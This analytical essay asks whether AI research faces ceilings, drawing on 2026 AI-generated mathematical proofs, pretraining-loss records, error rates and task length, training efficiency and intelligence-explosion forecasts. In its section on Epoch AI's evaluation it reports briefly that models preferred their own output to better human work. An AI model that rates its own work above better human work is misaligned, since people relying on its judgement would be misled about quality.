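The table assumes infinite productivity at every task done by machines, including telescopes. Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how good it is at a few of them. He expects that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but he expects much less in drug development and particle physics.

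His evidence for bottlenecks this strong comes partly from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the typical field was close to the harmonic mean. That study estimated the effect from differences between the people in research teams, so applying it to infinitely productive machines is a large extrapolation. He also points to his own field, economics, where a large regression that would take him a lifetime to solve by hand takes his computer a minute, yet progress has not sped up nearly that much.

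This is convincing evidence that extreme speed at one task can have little effect on a whole field, but it is less informative about judgement. A computer that solves regressions doesn't choose which regression to run or notice when a different dataset would answer the question better.

### Getting more from each experiment

A researcher who chooses better experiments adds cognitive work and also gets more from every hour of computing or laboratory time. In the production function, this is like multiplying K as well as L. If better choices triple what researchers learn from each unit of computing, the maximum speed also triples, from 5.7 to 17 times the original with ρ at −0.4 and equal weights. The cap still exists, but it rises with the quality of the experiments, which the formula does not limit.

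The post on compute bottlenecks says AI researchers can get more from the same computers by running smaller experiments and extrapolating from them, stopping unpromising ones early, designing them to be more informative, and making the code more efficient. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The post therefore favours a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which implies a cap of at least 32 times the present speed under equal weights.

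A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest AI systems, and that a more efficient algorithm doesn't let researchers run more of them. The post replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest systems grew faster than the total supply of computing, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is a good objection to the strictest version of the bottleneck. But the number of researchers and the amount of computing both grew over the same period, so the record doesn't show what better researchers could do with a fixed supply of computing.

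Better choices can probably relax the shortage much more in some fields than in others. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists detected it only in 2012, after building a machine powerful enough to look for it. Better theorists could not have replaced that machine, although better engineers might have built it sooner. In mathematics, researchers still have to find a proof, but they need no laboratory or patients to confirm it, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a suitable language.

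## Solved and open problems in mathematics and computer science

Mathematicians are held back less by slow experiments than almost any other researchers are, so mathematics is a good place to see what superhuman ability can achieve. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some of these problems have a best possible answer, much as a game does.

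### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of laying cable along each possible route. Computer scientists call the cheapest set of routes that links all the towns a minimum spanning tree. It contains no loops, because the company could drop a route from any loop and the towns would still be connected.

Finding this tree takes at least linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of routes, because an algorithm has to spend some time on every route. Suppose it never checks the cost of one route that is part of a loop. The best solution includes that route if it is cheaper than all the others and leaves it out if it is the most expensive. The algorithm gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A route that isn't part of any loop belongs to every solution, so the algorithm has to list it.

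In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song reached that limit with an algorithm that makes no random choices, published in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who quotes them in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), says that this had been a huge open problem for decades. His wife Dana had spent roughly two years on it.

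Very little speed was left to gain. A 1995 algorithm that makes random choices already found minimum spanning trees in linear time on average. The best running time anyone had proved without random choices, by Bernard Chazelle in 2000, was linear apart from a factor that grows extraordinarily slowly. According to Cristian's *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*, that factor is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist.

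In one sense, there was nothing left to gain. *Minimum Spanning Tree*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, records that Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm in 2002 that was provably as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, although nobody knew how fast that was. If the new algorithm uses edge weights only by comparing them, as the standard version of the problem requires, then the 2002 algorithm must also run in linear time. Mathematicians had an optimal method for 24 years without knowing its running time, whereas in Hex they knew who should win long before they knew how.

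A related problem began as a game that four researchers described in 1991. One player chooses a spanning tree of a network, and the other chooses a single link in the network. The second player's score is the length of the detour through the tree divided by the length of the link. Hajiaghayi (2026) proved in *Logarithmic Embeddings into Probabilistic Spanning Trees for Distances and Capacities* that, with the best play on both sides, the average score grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of points in the network. In some networks it does grow that fast, so no slower rate can be guaranteed.

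Other problems are close to their limits but haven't reached them. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding the shortest routes from one point to all others. Its expected running time is linear apart from a term that grows like n log log log n, where n is the number of points. The triple logarithm is only about 3 when n is 10^80.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

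Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven half-size multiplications instead of eight, which reduces the work to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. The product has n² entries, so ω can't be less than 2. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

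| Date | Best upper bound on ω | Distance above 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.5574 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.1255 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.121339 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.121177 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0 |

AI contributed to both of the 2026 bounds in the table, in different ways. In August, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound by 0.00016 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They kept the approach that had produced the earlier records, but reformulated its core optimization problem and used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs with language models, to refine their method for solving it. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound by another 0.00002 with the same approach.

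An OpenAI model started instead from formulas for multiplying polynomials. It reached an exponent of 2.258 in late September and 2.25 in early October. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) then showed that the ingredients of that proof can't give a better bound, which left open whether some other method could. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method using only arithmetic operations can, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, describes rebuilding that version independently and running it through two proof checkers, which both accepted it.

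Before October, both the record of past improvements and the obvious lower bound of 2 would have given misleading estimates of the headroom. From 1990 to August 2026, researchers covered less than 4% of the distance to the true limit, so hardly any further improvement seemed possible. The lower bound left room for a fall of 0.371, three times the fall that was actually possible. The long plateau was a limit of one family of methods, much as Leela's chess network stopped improving with more search while it still played badly.

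Experts didn't foresee the outcome either. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls that he would have taken about a month without improvement as a sign that 2.25 might be optimal, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had expected proving that ω is above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

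This limit, like the one in chess, depends on the rules. The proof covers only algorithms that add, subtract, multiply and divide, so one that manipulates the individual bits of the numbers might do better. Gasarch reports that most people expect the same limit to hold for bit-manipulating algorithms, but expect a proof to take a long time.

### Yes-or-no questions

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities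 certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The first proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, and a version of 76,000 lines followed five days later. Rubinstein (2026) checked both in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The second proof is more than 200 times as compact, but a scale with only two results, true and false, would show no progress after the first.

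The proof can only be shortened so far. A computer could in principle find the shortest valid proof by testing every text shorter than 76,000 lines of a given width, because there are only finitely many. In practice, this search is as hopeless as solving chess by examining every position, and the shortest proof might be hard to learn from. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the argument, but its central inequality rested on thirteen assumptions that the guide didn't prove. Making the proof understandable may well take longer than finding it did.

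The proof also gives mathematicians more results to build on. It covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which applies to a wider class of functions and which many published theorems assume. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalized hypothesis was true. Since 2002, mathematicians have had a fast test that doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so the practical gain in that case is small.

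Another settled yes-or-no question concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products of the matrix's entries, like the determinant but without the minus signs. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix grows faster than any polynomial in n. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November 2026. Aaronson explains that Anthropic's proof gives a higher minimum number of steps than OpenAI's, but that both minimums are far below the roughly 2^n steps of the best known method. The number of steps actually needed is still unknown.

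### Proofs that settle or reopen other problems

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians already knew that this conjecture implied, in every dimension, both the restriction conjecture, which is also about waves, and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result, and *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) describes it as a new proof of Kakeya for all dimensions.

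This is hard to fit into the random-draw model, because one proof yielded at least three theorems. The proof also removed three problems worth solving, including any remaining cases of Kakeya that a mathematician might have hoped to prove separately.

Another result in the same announcement reopened questions that people had treated as closed. OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which stated, roughly, that the time needed to solve one standard logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had used this unproven hypothesis to derive limits on how fast algorithms for many other problems could be. Those limits may still be correct, but they now need other support.

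### Whether worthwhile problems run out

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list can settle every question about whole numbers. Mathematics therefore can't be finished the way checkers can. But we can infer little from this about the supply of worthwhile problems, since most true statements, such as one giving the product of two 50-digit numbers, interest nobody.

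If a worthwhile problem must be short enough for someone to read, the supply is finite. But there are 10^2,000 ways to fill 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 symbols, so it hardly matters whether the supply is infinite, and it matters much more how quickly the value of the remaining problems falls. Suppose there are 1,000 problems, with the second best worth half as much as the best, the third best a third as much, and so on. The top ten then hold 39% of the total value. A researcher who solved the problems in order of value would see returns fall sharply with 990 still unsolved.

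The best-known evidence for falling returns comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) divided the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. The regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, growth per researcher halved about every 13 years.

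These figures are strong evidence that constant percentage growth takes more and more researchers, but weaker evidence that each researcher discovers less, because doubling a chip's transistor count adds far more transistors today than it did in 1971. The choice of scale matters here as it did with Elo. The study also covers researchers of roughly constant ability, so it can't show whether much better ones would struggle to find the remaining ideas.

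Matrix multiplication supports both sides of the argument. Ideas got harder to find for 36 years, and then a new approach closed the whole remaining gap within weeks. Researchers soon extended the bound to other kinds of numbers and to rectangular matrices. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) adapted the proof to give an explicit algorithm, which the original lacked, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) draws further consequences from the same method. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches OpenAI's October results for techniques that mathematicians could reuse. Such techniques are like the new ingredients in Charles Jones's model of research. Most of this follow-up work, however, is probably worth less than the result it builds on.

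Famous problems may run out long before worthwhile ones do, so prizes and headlines could become rare while useful work continues. A problem usually becomes famous because good mathematicians fail to solve it for decades. If AI systems solve new problems within days, few will have time to become famous.

How useful a result is depends on what research is for. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* (2026), the computer scientist Clément Canonne asks whether his field exists to create knowledge for its own sake, to teach students or to solve problems that matter to society and industry. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake could count the new value of ω among the best results of the century. But it does almost nothing to make computers faster, because it describes how the work of multiplying matrices grows when they are very large and doesn't speed up existing chips.

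### What the 2026 proofs can measure

The proofs show that it was possible to surpass the best human achievement in mathematics. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so they didn't fail for lack of interest. This refutes any version of the argument from games that places human mathematicians near the limit of possible performance.

Measuring the return to researcher quality is much harder. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核*, reports that OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 research problems and that the company's collection contained 375 series of results, or about one series for every eleven problems. Each selected result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. If the unsuccessful attempts took equally long, each series took about 32 hours. But we can't tell from the successes alone how much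 was due to the quality of each attempt and how much to the number of attempts, because better draws and more draws have exactly the same effect in the random-draw model.

Human guidance varied at least as much. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. Khanna and his co-authors reported "minimal human intellectual intervention" in finding their main ideas. The three projects also used different models, so comparing them can't separate the model's ability from the help it received.

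A better test would give several models of different ability the same problems, computing power and guidance. Nobody would still have a scale for how much one solved problem is worth relative to another, and a simple count would treat resolving the Riemann hypothesis as equal to finding a new spanning-tree algorithm.

### Checkable and open-ended work

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, as described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose ideas had led to the linear-time algorithm for spanning trees, averaged 65%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

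In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A proof checker makes several of these weaknesses matter less. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt. With a checker, it has a 95% chance of finding and identifying at least one correct proof in 300 attempts. If it can't tell which proofs are correct and has to pick one at random, its chance of success is still 1%.

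OpenAI published the problems its model solved, while Epoch graded ordinary attempts at set tasks, so part of the contrast between Epoch's results and the proofs comes from comparing an average with a maximum. The contrast is still important, because where nobody can check results easily, people can't safely keep the best attempt and discard the rest, and the average matters much more.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the mathematical proofs are a poor guide to research as a whole, much of which involves deciding what to study and what the results mean. The gap could narrow if models learn to judge their own work better, or if researchers make more questions checkable. In Epoch's test, the gap was still wide in November 2026, even for models that could do excellent mathematics.

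Mathematics combines a game's clear feedback with an open-ended supply of goals. A program can learn from a proof checker much as AlphaZero learned from the rules of chess, and after proving one theorem it can go on to another. The checker only verifies proofs, and doesn't show which theorem to try next or which ones are important. While working on the exponent of matrix multiplication, OpenAI's model proved a result about networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. That result implied that ordinary logic circuits for the task must grow faster than the length of the list, which settled a question from the 1970s. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed this implication until two outside mathematicians read the paper and pointed it out.

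## Whether progress in AI software has a ceiling

The argument from games concerns AI systems that improve other AI systems, so it matters whether that kind of research runs out of improvements. AI developers, like mathematicians with a proof checker, have a quick automatic test for part of their work. After changing how a language model learns, they can measure how well it predicts text that wasn't in its training data. Scores on this test can't improve forever, but we can't tell from that limit alone how much better AI systems could become.

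### Pretraining loss and its floor

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates how these predictions are scored, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigns 25% to "chocolate", its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. At 80%, the loss is 0.22. Pretraining loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over all the tokens in a test text.

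The loss would be zero only if the model predicted every token with certainty, and ordinary text isn't that predictable. "I really like" could continue with "music" or with many other words. Suppose one token in twenty in a file is a random digit, and every other token can be predicted with certainty from the ones before it. However intelligent a predictor is, it can do no better than give each digit a probability of 10%, so its average loss can't fall below ln 10 / 20, or about 0.12.

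Researchers often describe the approach to the floor with the formula

L = E + A/C^α,

where L is the loss, E is the floor, C is the computing used for training, and A and α are constants fitted to data. The part above the floor, A/C^α, is the reducible loss. With a widely used estimate of α, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving it takes about 90 times as much computing. The next halving takes another 90 times as much and lowers the loss by half as many points. Returns to computing therefore saturate on this measure if the training method stays the same.

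### OpenAI's record

Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, but OpenAI did in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards and released OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's code that the models had not trained on. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures, and the last column below converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability each model gave the correct token.

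| Point in the record | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fits two connected straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. But the formula above implies that the yearly fall should get smaller if computing grows by a fixed percentage each year, because the reducible loss then shrinks by a fixed percentage too.

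The faster fall shows that OpenAI's models had not reached the floor by early 2026. It doesn't show how far away the floor is now, because the floor for OpenAI's code sample is unknown. The next table applies the 90-fold rule to the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 under four assumptions about the floor. The rule comes from other data, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Assumed floor | Share of reducible loss removed | Equivalent increase in computing |
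|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71% | 3,400 times |
| 0.50 | 37% | 19 times |
| 0.30 | 25% | 6 times |
| 0 | 16% | 3 times |

The models have little left to gain if the floor is 0.70, but most of their possible progress remains if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects models to enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70, which implies a floor below that range but doesn't narrow the possibilities much further. The new trend also can't last long in its present form, because a model at 0.76 that improved by 0.156 a year would predict every token perfectly in under five years.

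### Why the loss fell faster

One possible cause is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Pachocki forecasts that AI could help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but the faster fall began in early 2026. Forum user gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply that research and use computing power it had previously been unable to use well.

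If gw is right, the slow and fast periods should be measured as one. METR's fitted fall then averages about 0.05 a year over the four years from late 2022, roughly twice the earlier rate instead of seven times. Progress of that kind doesn't require any change in the quality of the researchers. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but treats it as the default until someone offers a better one. That seems reasonable, since the slope changed less than a year ago.

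The measurements may also exaggerate the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small and that Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact. The post expresses doubt about Ord's worry, but notes that OpenAI began dividing text into tokens differently with GPT-4o and that the published figures may not correct for this. If tokens became 10% longer on average, a model that predicted text equally well would have a loss of 1.00 per token instead of 0.91. Real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore have looked like a plateau.

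A chart of loss against time also can't show how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from more computing. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against the amount of computing used for training. That chart would show whether OpenAI's models learned more from each unit of computing, which is the kind of progress better researchers would contribute to most directly.

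### Better models at the same loss

Even a model at the floor could become more capable, because developers train language models further after pretraining. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not reflect this later training. GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

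Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how common this is among reasoning models that anyone can download. He estimated that if pretraining loss stayed constant, their capability scores would rise 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models actually rose (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, progress would be roughly half as fast once pretraining loss reached its floor. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold there, particularly if developers had no other way left to improve, because gains from later training might themselves depend on regular improvements in the models they start from.

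Loss is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do. In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raised the typical probability of the correct token by only seven percentage points, yet models went from writing fluent text to solving famous open problems.

### Errors and the length of tasks

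In his fourth post for Princeton CITP, Felten models an AI system as making separate decisions, each of which is right or wrong. If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one is worth W and the error rate is e, the average value of a decision is R − e(R − W). For example, if a right answer earns $10 and a wrong one costs $90, a person who errs 5% of the time earns $5 per decision, a system that errs 1% of the time earns $9, and no system can earn more than $10. Felten compares the curve, which rises suddenly once the system overtakes people, to a step.

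One reader asked whether a sudden step in nearly every task at once wouldn't amount to a singularity. Another pointed out that people and machines make different mistakes, so an AI system could be useful before it overtakes people, by flagging cases where the two disagree. Felten noted that people may use more of something when its quality improves. The value of each decision would then level off while the number of decisions kept growing.

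The analysis changes again when decisions depend on each other. Fogelson and colleagues describe a task of n steps that fails if any step fails. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n. This equals one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε), which is about 0.69/ε when ε is small.

| Error per step | Value per decision in the example | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
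|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 1% | $9.00 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.1% | $9.90 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.01% | $9.99 | 6,931 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% adds nine cents to the value of a decision and makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same system. One checks its code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so she soon sees little difference between good models and slightly better ones. The other wants to leave it working alone as long as possible and keeps noticing improvements.

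Task length has no upper limit, but increasing it can still take a great deal of computing. In the same paper's simplified model of pretraining, the error per step is proportional to the reducible loss, and cutting the error to a tenth would take about three million times as much computing with unchanged methods. Reinforcement learning and better methods can reduce the amount needed.

### Which measure suits research

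Much of AI research consists of long series of steps that depend on earlier ones. A researcher has to write the code for an experiment, run it, find out why it failed and compare the results fairly, and a mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong. The length of the tasks an AI can complete is a better measure of its ability to do this work than its accuracy on separate questions, because it shows how long the AI can work before a person has to check the results.

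But the saving in people's time has a ceiling too. In a project of 10,000 steps, a person who checked the work every 69 steps would make about 145 checks. Checking every 693 steps would take 14 checks, and every 6,931 steps, one or two. If each check takes an hour, the first tenfold improvement saves about 130 hours and the next saves about 13. The gains continue only if researchers attempt larger projects as AI becomes able to complete longer tasks, and the formula does not imply that larger projects are worth proportionally more.

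The assumption that every step must succeed is also too strict for research. A researcher who notices and fixes 90% of mistakes lowers the effective error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and can complete tasks ten times as long without making fewer mistakes to begin with. Many steps, such as testing an idea that turns out to be wrong, can fail without ruining the project. In a search where a reliable test can identify a success, one success in a hundred attempts may be enough.

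Steps aren't independent either. Suppose a model's 1% error rate comes entirely from one kind of problem that it always gets wrong. It can complete a task of any length that avoids this problem, but it fails every task that includes it, however often it tries again. Similarly, if a model misunderstands a project at the start, it can do every later step correctly and still reach the wrong answer. In such cases, a lower average error rate doesn't let the model complete longer tasks in the way the formula predicts.

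Choosing what to work on is even harder to express as an error rate. Two systems that both complete 693 steps could differ greatly in how much they discover if one chooses better experiments. So task length is probably a better measure of the ability to carry out research than of research taste, and it gives no direct evidence of a ceiling on either.

### How efficient training could become

Limits on efficiency are easier to define. Developers can ask how much computing it takes to train a system with a given capability, and how far better software could reduce that amount. They measure progress in effective compute, the increase in computing that would have given the same improvement with the old methods. A method that needs a tenth as much computing adds one order of magnitude of effective compute. Each capability must have some minimum, because the computing needed for training can't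 fall below zero.

Patel and Han (2026) measured past gains in training efficiency in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using combinations of each year's best public training method and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude in six years. These models were trained with at most 10^19 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, so the results could differ at larger scales.

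The sources of improvement may have different limits. Selecting better training text from what people have written helps less as the selection nears the best possible, although AI systems can also write new material or generate problems for each other. Better learning methods would let a model learn more from the same text.

Comparison with the human brain suggests that AI training could be much more efficient. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. Rough estimates of the brain's processing range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, which gives 10^22 to 10^26 operations in total. If a developer needed 10^27 operations to train a system of similar ability, matching the brain's efficiency would reduce that by one to five orders of magnitude. But people inherit much of the brain's structure from evolution, so this comparison may leave out a large part of the computation. The brain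 also doesn't set an upper limit on efficiency, because there is no reason to think that evolution found the most efficient way to learn.

The limits that can be proved are too loose to be very useful. A system that has to learn a billion unrelated facts must perform at least one operation for each, so training it takes at least 10^9 operations. That would leave room for up to 18 orders of magnitude of improvement from 10^27. The true minimum may be much higher than the provable one, as happened in matrix multiplication, where OpenAI's proof of November 2026 put the exponent for arithmetic methods at 9/4, well above the obvious bound of 2.

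Forecasts of rapid progress assume that several orders of magnitude of improvement remain. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate of about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI systems take over all AI research at a company. The estimate is based on how much faster research would go than when people did it. It assumes that this much improvement is possible, so using it as evidence of that would be circular. The post also guesses that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10^25 operations would be three to eight orders of magnitude past the point where programs first beat the best human. If so, even a game with a ceiling can leave a lot of room above human ability.

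### A limit one or ten orders of magnitude away

Redwood Research also gives a speculative conversion rate for these gains. Each order of magnitude of effective compute could triple the number of copies of an AI researcher, make each copy 1.25 times as fast and raise its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations of the ability of people in the same profession. The last figure is based partly on GPT-4 scoring about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. The table extends this rate to ten orders of magnitude, further than the post does, and adds the two other rates given above.

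| | Limit one order of magnitude away | Limit ten orders of magnitude away |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3 times as many | 59,000 times as many |
| Speed of each copy | 1.25 times | 9 times |
| Ability | 1.2 standard deviations higher | 12 standard deviations higher |
| Task length, from pretraining alone | 1.4 times | 35 times |
| Time to reach the limit at the 2019–2025 pace | 3.6 years | 36 years |

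The last row also shows the most time that better researchers could save. If only one order of magnitude of improvement remains and ordinary researchers would find it within 3.6 years, even infinitely good researchers could bring it forward by at most 3.6 years. Once it was found, AI systems would improve only as fast as developers added computing power. With ten orders of magnitude left, better researchers could bring some of the improvements forward by decades. Software at leading companies may well improve faster than the public methods that Patel and Han tested, which would shorten both times in the same proportion.

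If the limit on AI software is ten orders of magnitude away, it would have little effect on the early part of an intelligence explosion. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or feedback too weak to sustain acceleration, could slow progress long before software reached that limit. A limit only one order of magnitude away would end the explosion almost as soon as it began, even if every other condition favoured it.

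It is hard to tell from continued progress whether AI software is near a ceiling. In the Hex experiments, each tenfold increase in compute brought the same gain until the programs were almost perfect. If efficiency gains in AI software behaved the same way, developers could be a factor of ten from the limit and still see improvements at the usual rate.

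## Estimates of the gain from better-than-human researchers

Better researchers could improve AI software years sooner, if research quality can rise far above the human level. Nobody has measured that gain directly, so forecasters estimate it from differences between human researchers and from how much progress extra research has produced in the past.

### Differences between human researchers

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, starts from differences in research taste. It guesses that the best researchers learn about ten times as much from each experiment as those at the 90th percentile of their profession, even though the two groups differ little in brain size, genes or experience. The distribution of research taste has a heavy tail and shows no sign of reaching a limit.

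The commenter infers that if the human population were trillions of times larger, it would include people with fairly ordinary brains who were at least ten times better than today's best scientists. AI developers also have more freedom than evolution had, since they could build minds that differ from human brains by a factor of up to 1,000 in size, experience and other respects. The commenter would be surprised if the best of those minds were only ten times better than the best person.

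Suppose AI researchers match the best human experts, and further research then doubles their taste. If each later doubling takes less time than the one before, progress accelerates until conditions change. This possible acceleration is called the "Tastularity". Even if the doublings slowed down, better taste would add to the gains from running more AI researchers at higher speeds.

We can check this reasoning on games. Chess grandmasters have much the same brains as club players, and human ratings never bunched together at a maximum. Programs went on to beat the best human rating by more than 600 points. In tic-tac-toe, many people are tied for first place, as we would expect at a ceiling. The reasoning gives the right answer for both games. It is less informative about how much headroom there is, since Hex programs improved at a steady rate until they played almost perfectly.

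The tenfold difference is also only an impression. A successful researcher attracts more computing power and better colleagues, so a small difference in taste can grow into a large difference in results. Past experiments also contain limited information, which counts against the commenter's suggestion that somebody with enough taste could do without new ones.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that better taste is one more way to convert better algorithms into research labour. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a company can run ten times as many AI researchers on the same computers. Greenblatt guessed that taste might raise the gain in labour to the power 1.3, so a tenfold gain would become about a 20-fold one. He thought developers could teach AI systems taste by having them predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more practice than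 a person could get, but he had no strong view on how much this would add.

### What researchers' pay can show

Large gaps in pay may not mean that a few researchers are far better than the rest. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the stars at leading AI companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as the average postdoctoral researcher. But the essay argues that we should expect large pay gaps even if the stars were only slightly better.

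The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It arises when one person's work can reach a large market and buyers can't make up for lower quality with greater quantity. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a margin of about 1%, and most people don't know who came second.

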